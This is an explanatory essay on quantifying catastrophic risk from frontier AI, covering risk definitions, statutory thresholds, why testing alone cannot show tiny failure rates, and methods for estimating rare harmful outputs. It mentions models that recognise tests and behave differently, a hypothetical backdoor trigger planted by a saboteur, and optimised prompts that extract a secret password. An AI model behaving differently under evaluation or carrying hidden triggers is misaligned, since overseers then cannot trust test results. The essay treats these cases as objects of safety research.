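# Measuring catastrophic risk from frontier AI systems, and deciding when a closed system may be opened

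## What it means to put a number on an AI system's risk

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools, software and safeguards around it. The same model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and work through long tasks on a computer by itself. Governments and researchers fear that such a system could contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on that scale.

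Lawmakers in several American states and in the European Union now expect large developers to assess catastrophic risk, but they have mostly left the method open. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Regulators therefore receive qualitative descriptions and results from competing approaches, which they cannot easily compare.

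### Three questions and a worked example

Older industries have a definition of risk that most later work builds on. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The analyst answers by listing scenarios, each scenario *s* with its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of these triplets, *R* = {(*s*, *p*, *x*)}.

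Suppose a company runs an AI system for a year, and an analyst thinks of three ways the system could do damage. The figures here are invented.

| Scenario | Chance in the year | Damage | Chance × damage | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system deletes a customer's data | 0.2 | $1 million | $0.2 million | 0.2105 |
| A criminal uses it to rob a bank | 0.01 | $100 million | $1 million | 0.0105 |
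| A criminal uses it to shut down a power grid | 0.0005 | $10 billion | $5 million | 0.0005 |

The fourth column adds up to an expected loss of $6.2 million per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives money per year as the unit in the general case. The analyst fills in the last column by adding the chances from the bottom row up, which works only if the scenarios do not overlap. Plotting that column against the damage gives a falling staircase, and smoothing the staircase gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve.

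They thought the curve described risk much better than the expected loss did. A firm that is certain to lose $6.2 million every year has the same expected loss as the firm in the table, but the two face quite different futures. The curves of two systems may also cross, with one system worse for small accidents and the other worse for large ones. Deciding which system is riskier then requires deciding how much weight to give large losses.

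Four-fifths of the expected loss in the table comes from the power grid scenario, where the analyst has the least experience to draw on. The expected loss rises to $51.2 million if that scenario's true probability is ten times higher than estimated, and falls to $1.7 million if it is ten times lower. Any estimate of catastrophic risk has this weakness, because the rarest scenarios account for most of the expected loss.

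The list may also be missing a scenario. Garrick, looking back on the field, called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He and Kaplan proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability in the same way as the rest, starting from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence has some weight for a type of reactor that has run for decades, but very little for an AI system released last month.

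### Hazard, harm and the trouble with test scores

A hazard is a source of possible harm, with no probability attached. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one because the ship is a safeguard. In an AI system, the hazard is often a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. The harm would come later, if somebody used that skill to attack a hospital, for example.

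Standards define risk differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to Guide 51 because protecting human life comes first for frontier AI. The choice matters because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are outside the company, and a company can meet all of its own objectives while they bear the risk.

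Much of what developers publish is about the hazard. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with graded answers, and its result is the share a model gets right. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of hard virology questions correctly. An analyst estimating expected deaths per year would still need to know how many people wish to start an epidemic, how many of them lack only the knowledge the model supplies, how often the safeguards stop them, whether they can get materials, and how far the disease would spread before health authorities contained it. Two systems with the same score can pose very different risks if one of them refuses to help.

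Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. A risk model is an explicit chain of events from hazard to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. They add that benchmark performance usually reflects several capabilities at once, so a score is an imperfect measure even of the hazard. A low score can be more useful than a high one, because if testers drew out everything the model could do and it still cannot do the task, the first step in the chain cannot happen.

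Risk depends on the whole system, so testers who examine only the model can miss much of it. A language model by itself only produces text. With a web browser, a command line and scaffolding (software that lets it plan, use tools and correct itself over many steps), the same model may be able to break into a computer. Filters and account bans reduce the risk. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat the system, including its tools and interfaces, as the thing to assess. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), instead applies to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. But a developer can raise an existing model's risk by connecting it to powerful new tools, with hardly any further training.

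### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total probability and size of harm from a system. Marginal risk is the harm the system adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. For example, a new system might raise the chance of a biological attack in a given year from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and attackers might use it in two of every three attacks. The absolute risk from the system would then be 2 in 10,000. Its marginal risk would be 1 in 10,000, because half of the attackers who used it would have carried out an attack without it.

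SB 53 contains a marginal test. A developer may leave out the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's.

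Without some such condition, a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large increase. If assessors count only the risk each new system adds to the one before, ten releases in a row can each raise the chance of an attack by a tenth, leaving it about 2.6 times as high as it began. A developer deciding on one release may reasonably care about the marginal risk, but a government that has to prepare for the attack needs to know the total.

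### Chance and lack of knowledge

Someone who tosses a fair coin knows the long-run share of heads but cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains however much we study the coin. If the coin is bent, the long-run share of heads is also unknown. This adds epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as we observe more tosses.

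Kaplan and Garrick used separate words for the two meanings, "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They defined probability by comparison with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Aven (2010) likewise distinguishes situations that repeat from unique ones, where only the second meaning is available. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recommended combining the two by stating a probability for each possible frequency. The analyst in the example might put the power-grid attack at 1 in 2,000 a year and add that she is 90% confident the true frequency is below 1 in 1,000. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves, which is wider the less she knows.

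Most of the uncertainty about frontier AI risk comes from lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the short historical record, to outside researchers' lack of access, and to developers fitting billions of internal values to data instead of designing the parts by hand, which leaves them no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. A published probability of catastrophe therefore largely reflects the available evidence, and one new experiment can change it by a large factor when nothing else has changed. Even if Kaplan and Garrick were right that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same figure, outsiders seldom have the evidence that developers have, so their figures may differ.

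### How large a catastrophe is

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition specifies the kinds of incident and the minimum harm, but "foreseeable and material" sets no numerical threshold for probability.

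State legislators have revised how much harm counts as catastrophic. An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the final text sets it at 50. New York first defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). It later adopted California's definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois has since enacted nearly the same wording, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

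Researchers who survey experts often use "catastrophic" for much larger harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about harms over five years. They reserved "catastrophic" for outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. On this scale, an incident that kills 60 people is "substantial" and one that destroys $2 billion of property is "severe", though both are catastrophic under California's definition.

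The two definitions also imply different dollar values for harm to people. California's thresholds equate $1 billion with 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $20 million per person. The survey's thresholds equate $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that the harms they placed at the same level may not be equally severe. They placed lasting authoritarian rule level with a million deaths, but say it might be closer to a hundred million. They also asked about harms such as unemployment, which would not result from a single incident of the kind California's definition covers. A probability from the survey therefore cannot simply be used as the probability of a catastrophe under SB 53, and any figure for catastrophic risk should be reported with its threshold.

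### Which decisions need a number, and how good a number

Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person takes a risk only for the benefit that comes with it, and refuses even a small risk if the same benefit is available more safely. Developers face such choices when they decide whether to train a model, deploy it, or publish its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify it. When they decide whether to train a model, they do not yet have a system to test. They cannot recall weights once they publish them, so the relevant risk covers all the years in which people may use them. A steady risk of 1 in 2,000 a year comes to about 1 in 100 over twenty years.

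Deciding how much to spend on safeguards also requires a number. Halving the chance of the power-grid attack in the example would cut the expected loss by $2.5 million a year, so a safeguard that did this would be worth up to that much if money were the only concern. An insurer would have to charge more than $6.2 million a year to cover the whole list, and it would need the curve as well as the average because it would have to pay out $10 billion in a bad year. Jackson and colleagues observe that scenarios without probabilities are difficult to use for choosing between safeguards or setting a limit on risk.

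Some of these decisions need better numbers than others, and people who argue over whether AI risk is "measurable" often have different standards in mind. The least demanding standard is ranking. An analyst may be able to show that one system is riskier than another, or that cyberattacks deserve attention before some other danger, without knowing how large either risk is. A developer can use a ranking to decide what to fix first, but not whether to release a system, because the safest of five systems may still be too dangerous.

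An order-of-magnitude estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth. For the power-grid attack, this would mean a true chance between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200 a year. Some current methods are designed for roughly this precision and give risk in bands; Jackson and colleagues describe one that adapts nuclear safety techniques to AI. A band is precise enough to compare with a limit well outside it. It would also be enough to reject a $1 billion-a-year safeguard against the power-grid attack, since the expected loss from the attack is only $50 million a year even at the top of the band. It is much too coarse for setting an insurance premium.

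A calibrated probability is the strictest standard. Forecasters are calibrated if, among all the events to which they give a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but nobody can check it for catastrophes that have never occurred. Any claim to calibration must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as the forecasters' record on more common events. Saeri and colleagues present their survey's percentages as a summary of what experts believe, without claiming that they are calibrated. They also warn that small changes in the definitions of the severity levels could have moved individual risks across the 10% mark they used for comparison.

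## Theoretical arguments that the risk cannot be measured

There are several arguments that no amount of work would produce a useful estimate of catastrophic risk. Engineers made one of them about aircraft software in the early 1990s. The others concern harms nobody has thought of, the lack of past cases and the pace of change.

### Testing takes too long

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, she solves

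(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, meaning that a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean trials, and more if any trial fails.

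Ricky Butler and George Finelli, engineers at NASA, applied the same model of failure to aircraft control software in a 1991 conference paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and expanded the argument in a 1993 journal article, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement that the software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Software that just meets this standard fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

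They also examined two ways around the problem. In one, engineers fix each bug as they find it and use the falling failure rate to predict when the software will be good enough. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

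The other way around the problem is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli argued that testers cannot establish independence by experiment at these low rates, because they would have to measure joint failures that are as rare as the system failures. An AI developer who adds a filter to a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has the same difficulty. A prompt that fools the model may also fool the filter, so the developer cannot multiply the two failure rates to find how often both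 fail.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in Britain, reached a similar limit from a different starting point. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a system run for *t* hours without failing. If the observer initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, the probability that the system survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year without failure therefore gives only even odds of a second such year, and 99.9% confidence for only about the next nine hours. Greater confidence requires evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

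A popular chatbot would be similarly hard to test. In this example, which uses invented figures, the chatbot handles 3 billion conversations a year, and a failure means giving a user working instructions for a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. Each test conversation takes a minute, and the developer runs 10,000 copies of the chatbot at once. The required number of tests follows from the 3/*n* bound.

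| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Clean test conversations needed | Time on 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 failures a year on average | 9 million | 15 hours |
| Fewer than one failure a year on average | 9 billion | 1.7 years |
| Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of any failure in a year | 9 trillion | 1,700 years |

However, a developer can speed up testing by copying software and running it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this helps. They kept the standard of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, assumed that each test took a tenth of a second, and varied how often the system received an input in normal use. A system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. With one input an hour it needs 32 years, and with one a month it needs 16 days, because a system that acts so rarely has few chances to fail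 on a mission. They set this result aside because flight controls never receive inputs so rarely.

It may matter a good deal for an AI system, since most conversations are harmless whatever the model replies. Suppose that only one conversation in a million, or 3,000 a year, comes from someone seriously seeking a weapon. The developer can then test only that kind of conversation, and needs 9,000 clean trials to show fewer than one failure a year, or 9 million to reach the 1 in 1,000 standard. The testing time in the last row of the table falls from 1,700 years to 15 hours.

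This shortcut works only if the trials resemble real use. The 3/*n* bound applies to the population the tester samples, and attackers do not pick their prompts at random from it. They try variations until one works and then share it, so a single new trick can cause thousands of failures that could not be predicted from 9 million tests of older tricks. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Longer tasks bring back the original problem of testing time. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and a trial in which an AI system completes a month-long software project takes a month rather than a minute.

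Testers must also recognise failures. Butler and Finelli noted that judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Deciding whether a set of weapon instructions would work may take an expert several days or require laboratory tests. If the developer uses an automatic grader that catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the grader cannot detect some kind of failure, more testing will not reveal it. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand would leave 9,000 transcripts for experts to read after 9 million tests.

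The argument therefore holds against anyone who relies on testing alone to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. It is much weaker against claims about particular failures on short tasks, where testers can sample the dangerous requests well and grade the answers reliably. For these failures, a developer with enough computers can establish rates of one in millions. To show that failures are even rarer, researchers have to extrapolate from more common failures or prove mathematically that some failures cannot happen.

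### Nobody can list all the harms

These calculations assume that the tester knows which failure to look for. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described what is now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI poses a harder problem, because nobody can list all the possible events. The paper calls this "radical uncertainty", a term it takes from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King.

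One argument rests on a comparison with medicine. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and can estimate how much harm it does, so the regulator mainly lacks a probability. With an AI-designed biological weapon, the analyst doesn't know what the weapon would be or how an attacker would use it, so she has no well-defined event to assign a probability to. People also tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, named this the Lucretius problem.

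As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose imagining catastrophes and estimating their risk one at a time. A public agency or other organisation writes a detailed story about one catastrophe. In their example, a terrorist asks an AI system for a lethal chemical that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory, produces five vials of nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how large the losses would be. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and repeats the process with a new story, so each round adds a catastrophe that had not been imagined before.

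The paper gives a formula for how much an analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss if she skips the exercise. Let *λ* be the yearly frequency of the imagined events and *ξ* their average loss, so that the expected yearly loss is *λξ*. If she notices a share *π* of these events anyway, her estimate is too low by (1 − *π*)*λξ*. For example, if the expected loss is $50 million a year and she notices one event in five, her estimate is $40 million too low.

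But the formula compares her estimate with the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses are never checked against reality. They treat the underwriters' mistakes as random errors that average out to zero, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Underwriters who read the same reports and use similar software could easily err in the same direction, and then more rounds would not help.

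One group writes the scenarios and another group, the underwriters, estimates their probabilities. This guards against panic, because a sceptical underwriter can give a frightening scenario a probability near zero. If the underwriters share the writers' anxiety, the safeguard fails, and a single exaggerated scenario can push the risk estimate above the level at which a regulator would halt or delay the technology. An analyst who has worked through many scenarios may also become overconfident and underestimate the risk from events she has not imagined.

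The US government already runs roughly half of this procedure. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which it shares extreme losses with private insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and all but the smallest insurers in the program must estimate its cost. At least 90% of those insurers respond each year. In the 2026 scenario, attackers crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. One modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, produced losses of more than $240 billion. The program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

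Insurers in this exercise estimate their losses assuming the attack happens, and the Treasury does not need them to estimate how likely it is. The terrorism program is therefore good evidence that companies can estimate the cost of an event nobody has seen, but little evidence that they can estimate its probability, which is the harder half of the problem for AI. The three authors also concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, which would be hard to fit into an exercise built around one attack with precise map coordinates. They reply that many of the losses would resemble those from events insurers already study, and that in the autumn of 2001 people thought terrorism insurance was hopeless too.

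Experience with cyber insurance suggests that a market for AI insurance would take a long time to develop. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still lack data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are. Underwriters are careful partly because their employers pay for mistakes, but that incentive disappears for the largest harms, which insurers could not pay for. Trout (2024) proposed a government insurance programme for AI disasters but accepts that the financial case for it does not extend to existential risks, because governments could not pay for those either.

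An incomplete list of scenarios is still useful. Jackson and colleagues report a suggestion from their workshop that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk, since they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. If the combined risk from three scenarios exceeds a regulator's limit, the system fails the test regardless of what the list omits, provided the analyst has not overestimated those three. But a small total across every scenario she can think of does not show that the system is safe, because she cannot know how much risk she left out.

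### There is no catastrophe to check against

An insurer can compare its model of flood risk with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no such check. The catastrophes have not happened, and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Showing that a model is accurate would require comparing it with the very outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

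Neither a run of quiet years nor a single catastrophe would settle how high the risk is. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 100. A quiet year is 99.9% likely if the first analyst is right and 99% likely if the second is, so it is almost no evidence for either estimate. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely at the start would favour the lower one by only about 2.5 to 1 after a hundred quiet years. If a disaster happened in the first year instead, they would favour the higher one by 10 to 1, which is substantial evidence but well short of proof. Flood insurers can estimate risk better because they can compare many rivers over many decades.

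The absence of a catastrophe so far rules out very high risks. If ten frontier systems had each run for two years without causing one, an analyst could count 20 clean trials, and the 3/*n* bound would put the risk below about 15% per system per year. Lowering that bound to 1 in 2,000 would take 6,000 system-years without a catastrophe. The analyst would also have to assume that all the systems were equally dangerous, although developers keep making them more capable.

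Since no one can check the whole estimate, the workshop participants looked for ways to check parts of it. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. In an invented model of biological attacks, 20 groups a year try to make a weapon, 5% of them get a workable plan, and one in a thousand of those carries it out. The expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 10 to 40, the answer ranges from one attack every 2,000 years to one every 500. If the chance of carrying out the plan could be ten times higher or lower, the answer ranges from one every 10,000 years to one every 100. Better evidence about the final step would therefore narrow the estimate more than better evidence about the number of groups.

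Jackson and colleagues also mention Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a result among its inputs by averaging what each one contributes. An analyst can ask several groups of experts for the inputs and check whether the same ones rank as most important each time. If the ranking keeps changing, she has reason to distrust the model. A stable ranking is only weak support, since a consistent model can still leave out something that matters. Jackson and colleagues say that neither method guarantees a match with the real world.

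Experiments provide a firmer check on individual steps. Researchers can give one group of novices an AI system and another group ordinary tools, then compare how many in each complete a task. In the invented model, such a trial could test the 5% figure. If 10% of the groups turned out to get a workable plan, the estimate would double to one attack in 500 years. But the trial would not show whether real groups could carry out their plans, where most of the uncertainty lies, and volunteers may try less hard than terrorists. Researchers have long estimated the risk of rare accidents step by step. Jackson and colleagues cite the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear disaster down into smaller, observable events and gave each one a probability.

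Researchers can use these methods to show that an estimate is wrong, because one bad step invalidates it, but not that it is right, because the steps may combine in ways no experiment has covered. If an analyst says that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, others can therefore criticise and improve that estimate.

### The systems change faster than the estimates

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if the rate varied over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which would take even more testing. AI developers regularly retrain their models and change their filters and tools. A developer that released a new version every three months would have replaced the system six times before finishing the 1.7-year test in the table above, so the results would apply to a version that nobody was using.

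The world around the system also changes, as attackers look for new methods and defenders repair old weaknesses. Yet most current risk models describe one attack against one fixed set of defences. Jackson and colleagues doubt that such a model can cover a whole year, let alone several. Modellers could include the reactions of both sides, but they would then have to guess many more inputs.

The baseline for marginal risk, attacks carried out without AI, also becomes harder to measure over time. As criminals come to use AI routinely, records of unaided attacks become scarcer. The workshop participants expected that researchers might eventually have to recreate the baseline in trials with volunteers.

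Still, parts of a risk model change slowly. A new AI system may greatly improve an attacker's ability to write malware within months, but it has little immediate effect on how fast a virus spreads through a population or how long engineers need to replace a damaged power transformer. An analyst who keeps the steps separate can update only those that have changed. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with the evidence for it and the analyst's confidence in it, so that the analyst can tell which estimates new information has undermined. The participants generally preferred to revise a model when something important happened, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates.

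Such a revision can become necessary suddenly. In April 2026, according to Carpenter and colleagues' essay on terrorism insurance, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the dangers of a single new model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A bank that had estimated its exposure to cyberattacks in March would have had good reason to redo the estimate. The workshop participants worried, however, that both risk modelling and the testing of AI systems have too little money and too few staff to keep up.

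Rapid change is a good reason to put an expiry date on a risk estimate, and a short-lived estimate is enough for many decisions. A developer that runs a system on its own computers can reassess the risk every few months and restrict access if the risk has grown. A developer that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them, so its estimate has to allow for attacks made with tools that do not yet exist. The argument from rapid change is therefore strongest when the decision is whether to publish weights, and updating the estimate frequently does not answer it.

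## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A test with no failures can still help estimate the failure rate, because some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. Researchers can extrapolate from these near misses. They can also make failures happen more often and correct for this in the estimate, or try to prove that failures are rarer than some limit. Each approach can support a much lower failure rate than the 3/*n* bound allows, but each relies on an assumption that the test cannot confirm.

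### Extrapolating from near misses

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt a thousand times and then answer it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given harmful output the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*. If the harmful output is one fixed sentence, researchers can calculate *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. A test of 1,000 prompts then yields 1,000 values of *p*, even if the model refused every time.

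The method, which the team developed mainly at Anthropic, converts each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

so that a plot of ln *S* against the score ends in a straight line. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* prompts, the highest score should be close to the one that a single prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

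*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and *p* = e<sup>−e<sup>−*ψ*</sup></sup> turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000. The scores at these two points are −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through them has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, ln *n* is 11.51, so the forecast score is −1.41 and *p* is about 0.017.

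| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no failures, but someone who found the worst of the 100,000 prompts and sent it 100 times would have about an 80% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

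The forecast depends on very few prompts. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had an elicitation probability of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to the particular test set.

The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

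The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues compared their method, which fits a line to the highest ten scores, with a bell curve fitted to all the scores. When they forecast how often prompts with a high elicitation probability would turn up, the line was wrong by a factor of about 6 on average and the bell curve by a factor of several thousand.

None of these forecasts covered more than about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but it was too expensive to check.

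The method also requires the test to contain the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real users' chatbot prompts that were labelled toxic in the dataset. They scored each prompt by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts may have done better because they generated their prompts from a single set of instructions for each substance, whereas real users send many kinds of prompt.

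Schwarzer and Niekum also built a case in which the method usually fails. They told a model to keep a password secret and wrote prompts to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text optimised by a computer search to break that particular model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, so the line is usually fitted only to the weaker attacks.

Failures caused by a single hidden trigger are even harder to forecast. Suppose a saboteur trains a model to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a certain 16-character code. Ordinary prompts could have the same scores with or without the sabotage, in which case the forecast would also be the same. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method can predict rare scores from common ones if the common ones carry no information about them.

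They therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained version in none. But the training set must include the dangerous kind of prompt, so the method would not help with a code that only the saboteur knows.

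### Making rare failures common

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied a simpler problem. They estimated how often small models, given random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), would output one particular token, which stood in for a harmful output. The models always output their most likely next token and had one, two or four layers, while large language models have dozens. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

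One approach was importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, *q*, in which failures are more common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in normal use, and *F* is the set of inputs that cause a failure, then

P(failure) = Σ<sub>*x* in *F*</sub> *p*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*x* in *F*</sub> *q*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

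The tester estimates the last sum by sampling from *q*, adding up *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) for every failure and dividing by the number of samples. Suppose 200 of 1,000 samples fail, and on average each failing input is 20,000 times less likely in normal use than under *q*. The estimate is 200 × (1/20,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need 100,000 runs on average to find one failure.

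Importance sampling still requires the tester to find failures, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a hash function, which scrambles its input into a code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But the tester can easily estimate the probability by treating the output as random.

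Their other approach tries to use this kind of reasoning. Just before choosing a token, the model computes a list of 512 numbers, called activations, which determine the score of every possible token. Wu and Hilton split each list into a component that favours the target token and a remainder. If the two are independent, any component can occur with any remainder, so 65,536 recorded lists give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token would score highest. For example, suppose this happens only when two independent events occur together, and each occurs once in 1,000 runs. The tester can calculate that they coincide once in a million runs, even though they may never appear together in testing.

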